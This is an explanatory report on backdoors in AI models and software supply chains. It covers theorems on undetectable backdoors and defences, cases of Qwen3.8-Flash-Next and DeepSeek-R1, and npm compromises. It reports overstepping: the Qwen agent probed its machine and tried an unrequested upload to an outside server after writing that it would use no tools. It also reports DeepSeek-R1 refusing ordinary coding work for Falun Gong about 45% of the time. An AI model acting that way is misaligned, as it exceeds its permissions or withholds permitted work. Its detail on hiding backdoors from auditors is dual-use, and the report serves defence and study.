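Following that order is harder for a company that fine-tunes its model every month, because it has twelve new models a year to test. A company that rents a closed model can't follow it at all, because the provider decides how and when to compress the model.

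## Mathematical limits on finding a backdoor

Even if the company audits its coding agent in exactly the form it will run, the best detectors available today miss some backdoors. Researchers keep improving these detectors, but several theorems limit how far the company can count on a future detector to catch every backdoor.

### No program can judge every program

The oldest argument concerns computer viruses. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, considered a program D that could always decide whether another program is a virus. Someone could then write a program P that runs D on P itself, does nothing if D classifies P as a virus, and infects other programs if D classifies P as harmless. D is wrong either way, so no such D can exist. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, concluded that defence against viruses is infeasible in large classes of systems.

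Rice's theorem, from 1953, is much more general. It shows that for any property of what programs compute, if some programs have it and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) applies similar reasoning to AI models, and sketches an adversarial model that would fool any program meant to verify all models.

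Rice's theorem is about a program's behaviour. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that it does not cover properties of a program's description, such as its size. An auditor can therefore enforce a ban on scrambled code in a package, as long as the ban defines scrambling by how the text looks.

An auditor can also verify the behaviour of particular programs, for example by proving that a program that loads the number seven and returns it is harmless. The theorems rule out only a method that always gives an answer and is right about every program. An auditor who may reject programs that are too hard to judge can avoid approving harmful ones, but will also reject some harmless ones.

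*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives two examples of this approach. The eBPF verifier, which checks small programs that extend an operating system's kernel, admits only those it can prove safe. With proof-carrying code, the code's author supplies a proof of safety and the user's computer checks it. Evans (2017) similarly argues in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless".

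Pérez-Acle also proves that anyone who watches a program for long enough will see any forbidden action it performs. But no amount of watching can confirm that every safe program is safe, because the next step might be harmful. For example, a program might check the even numbers from 4 upward and do harm if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true.

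The question becomes answerable if a program can run for at most T steps, because the auditor can run it for T steps in a sandbox and see what it does. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program, because someone can write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

Such programs seem to be rare unless somebody writes them deliberately. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short random programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an 8-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, but a 128-step test caught every unsafe program of any length. These results are less reassuring about attackers than about accidents, because attackers can delay the harm for as long as they like.

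Unlike a general program, a language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token it produces and accepts inputs only up to a certain length. The number of possible inputs is therefore finite, and an auditor could in principle try them all. This is hopeless in practice, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 different prompts of just 20 tokens.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that checking one finite system doesn't show what it will become after it modifies itself. That is a good objection for a component that keeps changing, but not for a pinned one, where the obstacle is the amount of computation required rather than undecidability. Cryptographers specialise in problems of this kind, which a computer could solve in principle but not in any realistic time.

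### A trigger that only its maker can produce

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses cryptography to study backdoors that no practical test can find. It describes a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The model does well when the bank tests it on applications it has held back. But the firm can get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, and could sell this service to applicants.

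Their most general method relies on digital signatures. The owner signs messages with a secret key, and anyone can check a signature with the matching public key. Producing a valid signature without the secret key would take an unrealistic amount of computing.

Suppose a model checks whether part of each input is a valid signature on the rest. Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so the model behaves normally on them. Someone with the secret key can add one, and the model then gives whatever answer that person wants. The model contains only the public key, so the trigger is not stored inside it for a scanner to recover.

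Goldwasser and colleagues prove that nobody without the secret key can feasibly find any input on which the backdoored model and the original give different answers, even after reading the backdoored model's complete description. Seeing some triggered inputs does not help an observer make new ones.

The paper defines two levels of undetectability, according to what the auditor can see:

- A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one by sending inputs and observing outputs.
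- It is white-box undetectable if no efficient test can do so even with the model's full description, including all its weights.

More exactly, for every efficient test A,

|Pr[A accepts a backdoored model] − Pr[A accepts a clean model]| is negligible.

A test is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A difference is "negligible" if it shrinks faster than one divided by any such power. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) notes that white-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee, because an auditor with the full description can also run any black-box test.

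The signature method works with any classifier but guarantees only black-box undetectability. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the part of the model that checks signatures. An auditor who examined the structure of a loan model, for example, might notice that part, because a loan model has no obvious need to verify signatures.

The construction for white-box undetectability uses much simpler models, networks with a single hidden layer in which the first set of weights is random and training adjusts only the last. The dishonest firm follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and cheats only in how it draws the random numbers. The numbers look random to every efficient test but contain a hidden pattern that the firm can exploit.

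This result means that a firm could prove it ran exactly the training program the bank specified, on exactly the bank's data, and still deliver a backdoored model. To guard against this, the bank would also have to supply the random numbers used in training or have some other assurance that they were generated honestly.

White-box undetectability has drawbacks for the attacker. The firm triggers this backdoor by adding the same secret change to every input, so an observer who sees one input before and after the change can trigger the backdoor too. In one version, as Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, people without the key can efficiently find manipulations that work better than the backdoor, so it gives its owner no special power.

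Goldwasser and colleagues also consider whether further training would remove a backdoor. They prove that someone can rewrite any neural network so that it gives the same answers but ordinary gradient-based training no longer changes it. A company that fine-tuned such a network would presumably notice that the network had learned nothing. The theorem therefore matters more for a company that runs a few rounds of training as a precaution than for one that needs to adapt the model.

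### Extensions to language models and deeper networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and Karbasi, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to networks that their makers have obfuscated. A firm might obfuscate a model for an honest reason, such as protecting trade secrets. The paper uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong cryptographic form of scrambling. If two programs behave identically, no efficient algorithm can tell their scrambled versions apart. The paper also defines undetectable backdoors for language models and constructs them using steganography, which hides messages inside ordinary-looking content.

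*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes indistinguishability obfuscation as still impractical. Bogdanov and colleagues add that, in this work, even the honest models have to contain obfuscated circuits. The theorem therefore does not cover the ordinary weights people download, and a buyer who received an obfuscated model could refuse it.

Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger result for a class of deep networks in July 2026. Their backdoor is statistically undetectable, which means that even an auditor with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish a backdoored model from an honest one. The theorem has three conditions:

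1. The first layer must be a random matrix that compresses the input, and training must leave it unchanged.
2. The remaining layers must roughly preserve distances, so that small changes in what they receive cause only small changes in what they produce, and vice versa.
3. The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, as the pixels of a digital image are.

If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, an auditor's advantage over guessing is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The theorem is informative only when the compression is very strong. The researchers' demonstration network, which processes pictures of clothing, compresses 784 numbers into 256. This makes √(m/n) about 0.57, which is only a loose limit on the auditor's advantage. Reducing it to 0.01 would take a compression of 10,000 to one.

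The theorem also covers only one kind of harm, in which the trainer can alter any input substantially while hardly changing the network's output. This could, for example, help someone defeat a system that matches images. The theorem does not show that the trainer can make an agent run a chosen command.

The table sets out what each theorem requires.

| Backdoor | What the auditor can see | Models covered | Unproved assumption |
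|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check (2022) | Answers only | Any classifier | One-way functions exist (calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse) |
| Random first layer (2022) | Weights and training data | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer | Certain lattice or planted-pattern problems are hard |
| Obfuscated network (2024) | Weights and structure | Networks that the maker has obfuscated | Indistinguishability obfuscation exists |
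| Compressing first layer (2026) | Everything, with unlimited computing power | Deep networks that meet the three conditions | None for undetectability; hard lattice problems for the trainer's special power |

Nobody has proved the assumptions in the last column, but much of modern cryptography relies on similar ones. A breakthrough that helped auditors by showing these assumptions to be false would also break many other security systems.

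### A game that the defender can sometimes win

All these results concern an auditor who has a model but no triggered input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied a defender who checks each input as it arrives. They describe a game about functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses an honest function and a distribution of ordinary inputs.
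2. Chance picks a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger but differs from the honest function on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either the honest function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can examine the function's full description. The attacker knows the defender's method but cannot choose the trigger. Without that restriction, the game would be hopeless for the defender. Suppose every function in a class returns "yes" for exactly one input. An attacker who could choose both the honest and backdoored functions after seeing the trigger could make the two cases look identical, since each function would single out one input.

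If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the class's VC dimension, which measures how flexible the functions are. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function giving every possible combination of answers. The defender's best chance of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC × ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender therefore wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/VC. For a class with a VC dimension of one billion, the backdoor would have to affect far fewer than one ordinary input in a billion. A secret phrase of five random words would easily meet that condition.

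A rarer trigger helps the defender. The defender first learns a new function from a small sample of the suspect function's answers. If the backdoor is rare, the sample will probably contain no trace of it. The defender then uses the new function to predict the answer to the suspicious input, repeats the process with new samples, and raises an alarm if most of the predictions disagree with the suspect function.

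The general method takes exponential time, which makes it useless for a large model. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast defence exists for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently. For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, the defence is even faster when all inputs are equally likely. The defender only has to check whether the input led to an unusually deep branch, because isolating a rare exception takes many questions.

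They also prove that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for the class of all reasonably small circuits. Even with the full circuit and the trigger, a defender would do little better than chance.

The positive results may not apply to real attacks, because real attackers usually choose their own triggers. The theorem's guarantee covers methods of planting backdoors that must work for a typical input, such as a service that makes the loan model approve any applicant who pays. It does not cover an attacker who plants a backdoor for one carefully selected date.

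### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) propose a defence meant to remove backdoors without having to detect them. They compare it to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

The idea comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. A user can correct for these errors without knowing which inputs cause them. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and has the program compute x + u, then y − u, and finally the sum of those two results. The u cancels out, leaving x + y. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so the user can repeat the process with new random numbers and take the most common result. After 101 repetitions, the majority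 would be wrong only about 1% of the time.

The same approach works against a backdoor that affects only a few special inputs, because the defender never relies on the model's answers to those inputs. The defender needs to query the model but not to see its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that versions of this approach work when the correct answers follow, or nearly follow, certain patterns, including linear functions, polynomials and a class of functions that contains shallow decision trees. They assume that the model is accurate on average, which the defender can test, but place no other restriction on how the attacker built it.

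The guarantees can require a very accurate suspect model. For linear functions of 100 variables, the basic method needs a suspect model that is usually correct to within 1/2,000 of a unit to give the defender an answer correct to within one unit. A refined method loses less accuracy if the errors in the real data are not malicious.

The harder condition for an AI agent to meet is that its correct answers follow the required pattern. A request to repair a web server has no known linear formula for its correct answer, and nobody has shown how to split it into random requests whose answers combine into the correct one. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models in future.

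The 2022 paper suggested a simpler defence, adding random noise to the input several times and averaging the model's answers. This can neutralise a backdoor that relies on very small changes to the input. But the defender has to know roughly how large those changes are, and an attacker who learns how much noise the defender uses can make larger changes.

### Whether ordinary models are covered

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard assumptions, some backdoors in classifiers escape every efficient test. Their conclusion that, under the same assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is too broad if read literally, because they did not prove that most backdoors escape such tests. The AI agents in the Lazarus study found more than half of the edits they were given to look for.

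No white-box theorem described here covers an ordinary trained language model. The proofs for the simple networks compare a backdoored model with honest models whose random weights follow a known distribution. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* explains that a pre-trained model's weights have no known distribution, and that signals passing through many layers add further complications. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), the earlier work left open whether white-box undetectability is possible for general models.

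Researchers are trying to close this gap. Bogdanov and colleagues mention two constructions from 2026 for practical image classifiers. One has a proof that relies on a computational assumption. The other has evidence that the backdoor survived several defences, which is a much weaker result than surviving every possible test.

No one has proved that undetectable backdoors exist in ordinary models. A detector could therefore work well in practice, and experiments can measure how well, but the lack of a proof does not guarantee that auditors can find every backdoor.

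The black-box theorem is easier to apply because it covers any classifier, and the same idea plausibly extends to a language model large enough to check a digital signature. An auditor who can only query a rented model should therefore not expect any amount of testing to rule out a deliberate backdoor.

### Whether the original weights help

If an outsider has altered a published model, an auditor can often get around these theorems by comparing its file with the original, which will show that the weights differ. Comparing the two models' answers may reveal no difference, since Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this method fails against the signature backdoor. Undetectability means that a backdoored model looks like some honestly trained model, not that it matches one particular file.

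The comparison is less conclusive for a fine-tuned version, and none of the theorems described here settles whether someone could always disguise a backdoor as ordinary fine-tuning.

If the original trainer planted the backdoor, the original weights do not help. Training a second model from the same data would not help much, because different random numbers produce different weights even when everyone is honest. An equivalent of Wheeler's test would therefore have to repeat the training and use random numbers that the buyer had chosen.

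### Whether repeated checks do better

Scanning the same weights again next year would not reveal a white-box undetectable backdoor. The definition of undetectability covers every efficient test, including tests nobody has invented yet, and a series of efficient tests is also an efficient test. A later scan could succeed only if someone broke the cryptographic assumption or the auditor had new information.

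A log of the model's use can provide such information. If someone triggers the backdoor, the auditor can replay the logged input and see the bad answer. With the random-feature backdoor, comparing the altered input with its original would also reveal the secret change. With the signature backdoor, the auditor would have proof of one bad answer but still could not produce another trigger.

The theorem about circuits from Christiano and colleagues limits this kind of checking too, since the defender in their game fails even when given the trigger. But the functions in that proof give a single yes-or-no answer that looks random, so nobody can judge from the answer alone whether it is right. By contrast, a monitor like the one in *SilentCall* can judge whether an agent's request to upload a password file fits what the user asked for, and the theorem does not rule this out.

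Pérez-Acle's result also supports monitoring a program over predicting its behaviour, because a monitor can block a forbidden action when the program attempts it. But someone has to specify the forbidden actions first, and a backdoored agent could still do harm using only permitted ones.

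## Whether hidden triggers are found in models people use

A company cannot use the experiments or the theorems to estimate how likely it is that a model it downloads contains a backdoor. That likelihood depends on what publishers and attackers do. When a released model misbehaves, it can be hard to tell whether someone planted a trigger or the model has an unintended fault.

### A blocked upload to Beijing

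Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model, in late August 2026. By late October people had downloaded it from Hugging Face more than three million times, according to Cornelißen's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026). On 26 October Cohere, a Canadian company that sells competing models to businesses and governments, reported in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* that the Qwen model had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a security test.

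The test came from a Microsoft benchmark that gives AI agents the work of a security analyst. Cohere asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious files that someone downloads with curl, a common file-transfer program, and then runs. According to *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026), the model instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the machine had, and read its network settings. Then it tried to upload a short test string to a storage area on Alibaba's cloud service. It had just written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools.

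The upload failed because Cohere's sandbox had no internet connection. Cohere wrote that on a developer's laptop, the request "would have reached the foreign server before anyone noticed". Franzen (2026) notes in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* that the upload contained only the test string and none of the information the model had gathered about the machine.

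When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule. Cohere puts the rate of the behaviour at fewer than one call in 100,000 across its tests. At that rate, it says, a service handling 10 million agent actions a week could see up to 100 such attempts. A test of a few thousand calls would probably miss behaviour this rare.

If the observed rate is based only on the single attempt for which Cohere published a record, the true rate could plausibly be more than five times as high, or only a fortieth as high. The observed rate is also an average over many kinds of task, and the behaviour might be more common in tasks that involve transferring files.

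Cohere did not accuse Alibaba of planting anything. Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reports that Cohere could not determine whether the behaviour was deliberate or a leftover from training. Alibaba was unavailable for comment that day and had not responded by 27 October, according to Cornelißen. It appears not to have replied publicly since.

### Restarting the model partway through

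Cohere looked for a trigger by giving the model the beginning of its own record and an unfinished command, then letting it continue the text hundreds of times. In 23% to 36% of the continuations, the model tried to contact an internal address where cloud servers get temporary access keys. When Cohere added an option that saves a download to disk, the share of continuations containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%.

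These figures are weak evidence of how often the model would start such a command by itself. Critics argued that Cohere had steered the model towards the network by giving it half a network command. Cohere replied that the original attempt had happened without this help. That is true, but it does not make the later percentages more informative. Cohere also published no comparison with other models, so it is unclear whether Qwen is unusual.

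Three days after Cohere's report, the security firm Check Point published an experiment in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). Its researchers restarted the model 64 times from the point after it had written the test string but before it wrote the destination. Wes (2026) reports in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* that the model produced 52 different destinations, some invalid and some apparently on the local machine.

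In another experiment, Check Point restarted the model from an earlier point, where it was checking whether curl and a similar program, wget, were available. Swapping the order of the two names, which should not matter, changed how often the model went on to write a network command with curl. But as Check Point acknowledges, both experiments began after the model had started to use a tool, so they do not show how often a fresh request would lead the model to that point.

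### A habit from training

Many researchers suspect that the upload was an unintended result of training. Сизов (2026), in *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади*, explains that companies train agents in thousands of practice environments and reward them for completing tasks. If many of those environments saved files to Alibaba's cloud, a model could learn to save files there by default.

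A model can act unsafely without anyone having planted a trigger. Anthropic has found that its own models can take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task, and Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang has seen Cohere's models pick up odd habits in training. "It's really hard to assign intention or motivation," Zhang told TechCrunch, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026).

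Other critics suggested, less convincingly, that the model was testing its detection rule by imitating an attack. Franzen notes that the task asked only for a rule, and that the rule was meant to catch a download followed by execution, not an upload.

The model behaved normally when Cohere repeated the prompt, which is evidence against a backdoor triggered by the wording of the task. The most reliable backdoors in the experiments described earlier worked at least 98% of the time, so a model with one would have had at most a 2% chance of behaving normally on the rerun. However, some of the Lazarus backdoors worked only about half the time. The trigger could also have been something that differed between the two runs, such as the date.

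The variety of destinations is evidence against a planted address. Check Point restarted the model with the original context, so any trigger in that context was still there. A backdoored model tends to repeat the output it was trained or edited to give almost word for word, so a planted address would probably have appeared each time. Someone could have planted a general tendency to upload files instead, but most of the files would then have gone to destinations of no use to the attacker.

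Someone may still have deliberately made an unreliable backdoor so they could deny it. Nothing published rules this out, but almost any strange behaviour would fit the same theory. An accidental habit seems considerably more likely. Wes similarly judges that the evidence supports an unsafe action but not a proven backdoor, and recommends withholding broad autonomy from the model until someone has investigated further.

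Cornelißen argues that intent hardly matters to a company running the model, because an agent should not be able to upload files to an unapproved destination whether the cause is a fault or a backdoor. That is right about permissions, but intent also affects what the company should expect next. If the work stays similar, uploads caused by a fault will probably stay about as rare as they are now, but a backdoor might cause them more often.

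### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

In November 2025 CrowdStrike published a study of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from another Chinese company. The researchers asked the model to write programs, sometimes adding details about who the programs were for. Without such details, 19% of the programs contained security weaknesses. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. References to the Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, were also associated with less secure code.

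The model refused to write code for Falun Gong in about 45% of cases, although its reasoning often contained a full plan for the program. CrowdStrike ran the model from its downloaded weights, so no outside filter could have caused the refusals.

Mentioning Tibet had a far weaker effect than the triggers planted in laboratory experiments, so "trigger" may be too strong a word for it. The planted triggers typically raised the rate of harmful behaviour from almost nothing to more than 90%, whereas mentioning Tibet raised an already high rate by less than half. The real effect may be even smaller, because the researchers tried many contexts, and the most striking result from a large set tends to be an overestimate.

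CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training a model to respond negatively to certain subjects could have unintentionally affected the code it writes. Researchers call this kind of side effect "emergent misalignment". Another possible explanation is that the model learned from text in which websites for small community groups tend to be amateur work.

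An accidental cause would not make the model safe for a Tibetan organisation to use. An ordinary audit would probably miss the problem, because the auditor would have to think of testing the sensitive detail. They would then need a little over 400 programs with the detail and as many without it to reliably distinguish a rate of 27.2% from one of 19%.

### What model hubs usually find

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone using a deliberate, harmful backdoor in a released model's weights against real users. The known examples are demonstrations. Inria planted a harmless trigger in Gaperon and disclosed it. In 2023 Mithril Security uploaded an edited model to Hugging Face to show how easily such a model could spread. The model gave a false answer about the first person on the Moon.

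Reports of "malicious models" on public hubs are common, but the malicious part is usually an ordinary program packed in with the model rather than a trigger hidden in its weights, which may be normal. Many model files use pickle, a Python format that can hold commands as well as numbers, and the commands run as soon as a user loads the file. In February 2024 the security firm JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face that contained malicious code, most of them in pickle files.

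Scanners can look for such commands, and a company can avoid most of the danger by accepting only safetensors files, a newer format that holds just numbers and labels. Neither measure helps against a backdoor in the weights, so the number of malicious files that hubs catch is a very poor guide to how many models have hidden triggers.

### How much a lack of cases proves

If B models in use contain a backdoor, and each independently has a probability d of being publicly exposed, the probability that none has been exposed is (1 − d)^B. With d at 1%, there could be 100 backdoored models and still a 37% chance that none had been exposed. It would take about 300 to bring that chance below the usual 5% threshold. With d at 50%, five would be enough.

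Nobody knows d, but there are reasons to think it is low. The trigger may not have occurred yet. If it has, a victim whose passwords were stolen may blame a package or a careless employee, and insecure code from a model looks like an ordinary mistake. Few people have searched released models systematically. In the Lazarus study, GPT-6 Astra flagged only one of 103 public models. Astra misses about a quarter of such edits, so even if that one was a false alarm, nearly 4% of similar models could contain one.

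The lack of known cases is still some evidence that attackers are not using backdoors often and against many companies, because someone would probably have noticed by now. A backdoor that steals data has to send it somewhere, and some of the millions of people who run these models log every connection. Cohere noticed an event that occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000, and within three days other researchers had examined its records and repeated part of the experiment. A backdoor that attackers reserved for a few valuable targets might have gone unnoticed.

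Attackers also have easier options. They have repeatedly stolen data through packages and tool servers, which takes no knowledge of how models work. This could explain why they have left weights alone. But AI agents can now help plant backdoors without any training, so the record, which mostly predates this ability, may understate the danger in 2027.

### What would identify intent

Investigators can often determine intent from a package's code, as with the NuGet time bombs, but for a model they have to rely on other evidence.

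A reproducible trigger would be the best evidence that a backdoor exists. Other people should be able to put it in a new task and see the behaviour, then change it slightly and see the behaviour disappear. Confirming a trigger takes much less work than finding one. If a suspected trigger works half the time, ten new runs have a 99.9% chance of showing the behaviour at least once. No one has published such a trigger for the Qwen upload. Even a reliable trigger would not prove intent, because ordinary training can also link a word to a bad response, as CrowdStrike suspects it did in DeepSeek-R1.

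Investigators should also ask whether the behaviour would benefit anyone. A backdoor for espionage would presumably send something valuable to a place the attacker controlled. The Qwen model tried to send a meaningless string to a storage area that did not exist when Franzen checked, although it may have existed during Cohere's test. The requests for access keys in Cohere's later experiments look more useful to a thief, but software on cloud servers also makes such requests legitimately. DeepSeek-R1's insecure code would be more suspicious if the extra weaknesses were all of one kind that an attacker could search for.

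The strongest evidence would be the training data, with records of who added what and why. If Alibaba's practice environments contained many routine uploads to its own cloud, the behavior would almost certainly be accidental. Examples that paired a rare phrase with an upload and served no training purpose would strongly suggest that someone planted it. Outsiders have neither the data nor the records for either model, and a publisher who had planted a backdoor would have a strong reason to leave those examples out of anything it released.

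## What continuous verification would require

Continuous verification means repeatedly checking a component's identity, contents and behaviour for as long as it is in use. A company that runs a model like Qwen3.8-Flash-Next can't wait for investigators to establish what its publisher intended, so it needs checks that work whatever the cause of the harm. These checks cost money every month, so each should be able to find something the first audit could not.

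A later check can do better than the first if the component has changed, someone else has found a problem, a better detector has come out, or the trigger has occurred.

### An inventory of parts

A company has to know which components it runs before it can check them. The usual tool is a software bill of materials (SBOM). The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* describes an SBOM as a nested inventory because it lists components and the components inside them. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a version for AI systems. It recommends recording each model's producer, version, lineage (the earlier model it came from) and a hash of its weights. It also recommends describing how data flows to outside services.

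An inventory lets a company check whether a problem reported elsewhere affects it, though it can't detect problems itself. In May 2026 an attacker published malicious versions of 42 of the 295 packages from TanStack, a family of open-source libraries for building websites, according to TanStack's *Postmortem*. A company with a complete inventory could have checked for all 42 within minutes. Similarly, if investigators found a backdoor in a popular base model, a company with lineage records could identify every fine-tuned version it had built from that model.

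Public information about models is often too thin for continuous verification. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated inventories automatically for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The required fields were always complete, but they do little more than identify the model. Fields for the model's description, limitations and responsible use were often weak or empty.

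Inventories also go out of date. In *SBOMs Under Pressure*, Trent (2026) warns that AI coding assistants add code and dependencies that never appear in a traditional SBOM. A company using them should regenerate its inventory at every build. For a remote tool server, the company can record the address and tool descriptions but not the code.

### Hashes checked at every load

Many companies compare a file's hash with the expected one only when they download it. Checking the hash at every load also detects changes made to the file later on the company's own machines. A computer that hashes one gigabyte a second needs only 16 seconds to check a 16-gigabyte model.

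The company can hash tool descriptions too, but it has to do so each time the client fetches them. The Deadbugz server changed its descriptions after the third tool call, so a check made only when the client connected would have found nothing wrong.

The list of approved hashes also needs protection. If a coding agent can edit its own configuration, a malicious component might get it to replace both a file and its recorded hash. The list should therefore be stored where neither the agent nor its components can write to it.

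Repeated hashing gives no new information about a time bomb or backdoor that was already in the approved file.

### Signed models and provenance records

Every legitimate update changes a file's hash, so a company that accepts updates also needs to know where each one came from. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool that hashes every file in a model and signs the resulting list, so that one signature covers the whole model.

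Provenance records can also cover how the model was made. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, a research system that produces a signed inventory during training, with hashes of the datasets and details of the computing environment. Other research systems use special hardware to make such records harder to forge. A buyer could use such a record to detect whether someone had swapped the dataset or the finished model. But a poisoned dataset also has a valid hash, so someone would still have to examine the data.

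### The TanStack compromise

The TanStack attack exposed another weakness in provenance. Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC on 11 May 2026, the attacker published 84 malicious versions, two for each of 42 packages. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* reports that one of these packages has more than 12.7 million downloads a week.

TanStack used "trusted publishing", in which npm accepts releases from a project's automated build system instead of from a person with a password. The build system receives a short-lived credential each time it runs, so there is no permanent credential for an attacker to steal. This is generally an improvement. An attacker who had stolen only a maintainer's password, as in the Mastra case, could not have produced a matching provenance record.

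The attacker got into the build system instead. According to TanStack, the attacker proposed a change to the project, and an automated test ran the proposed code before anyone approved it. That code left contaminated files in a storage area that the release process also used. When a maintainer later accepted two unrelated, genuine changes, the release process loaded the contaminated files, and the malware used the system's credential to publish directly to npm. The normal publishing step never ran, because the project's tests had failed.

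The malicious packages carried valid provenance records. CybelAngel calls this the first documented case among npm packages. The records correctly identified the project and build process that the packages came from, but they could not show that an intruder's code was running inside that process.

Anyone who installed an affected version also ran the malware, which looked for cloud, GitHub and remote-login credentials. It then tried to publish infected versions of any packages the victim maintained. An outside researcher reported the attack publicly at about 19:50. TanStack had no alerts on its own releases and considers itself lucky that the malware broke the tests, because a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

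Other attackers have since used the same method. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports ten malicious versions of another package in August, all with valid provenance. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) describes one more compromised package with a valid provenance record in September. In October, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reported a flaw in trusted publishing itself.

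A missing provenance record is a useful warning when a project normally supplies one. A valid record rules out some kinds of attack, but a company should still inspect the new version. TanStack suggests that provenance checks also detect releases from an unexpected step in the build process, which would have caught this attack.

### Fresh approval after every change

Someone or something then has to decide whether to accept the new version. If a company uses 500 packages and each has one release a month, it has to make about 24 decisions every working day, which takes four hours at ten minutes each. Reviewers may start approving changes without reading them. Some projects have already handed the decision to automated tools. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that other automated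 tools had merged 8.17% of the updates proposed by Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates.

A company can reduce the work by having a person review only certain changes. A new dependency, a new installation script, a reworded tool description or a scrambled file would be sensible reasons to stop an update. This rule would have caught the TanStack packages. The GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) lists a new dependency that came from GitHub instead of npm, and a scrambled file of about 2.3 megabytes that was missing from the package's list of contents.

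The same rule would probably have allowed the harmful version of postmark-mcp, which added one readable line. To catch that line, a reviewer would have to read every changed line and understand what the tool is for. A language model could do much of this reading, but the company would then depend on the model's error rate.

Approval also works badly for models. Nobody can read a few billion changed weights, so approving a new checkpoint means testing and scanning it again from the beginning.

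### Waiting before an update

A company can also wait a few days before accepting a new version. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* explains that Dependabot now waits at least three days before proposing a routine update. It cites a September 2025 attack on a group of npm packages with more than two billion weekly downloads. The malicious versions were available for only about two hours, but an automated tool can find and propose a new version within minutes.

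*Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes the engineer William Woodruff's argument for waiting seven days before adopting a new release. Woodruff examined ten prominent attacks and estimated that waiting would reduce exposure by 80% to 90%. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that eight of the ten had a window of less than a week. This is good evidence about noisy attacks, but all ten were prominent attacks that somebody discovered, so we can infer little from them about quiet ones.

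After attackers compromised the popular npm package Axios in March 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a setting on its computers that blocks packages newer than a minimum age. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) states that malware from the later TanStack attack reached two employees' devices that did not yet have the setting, which would have blocked the download.

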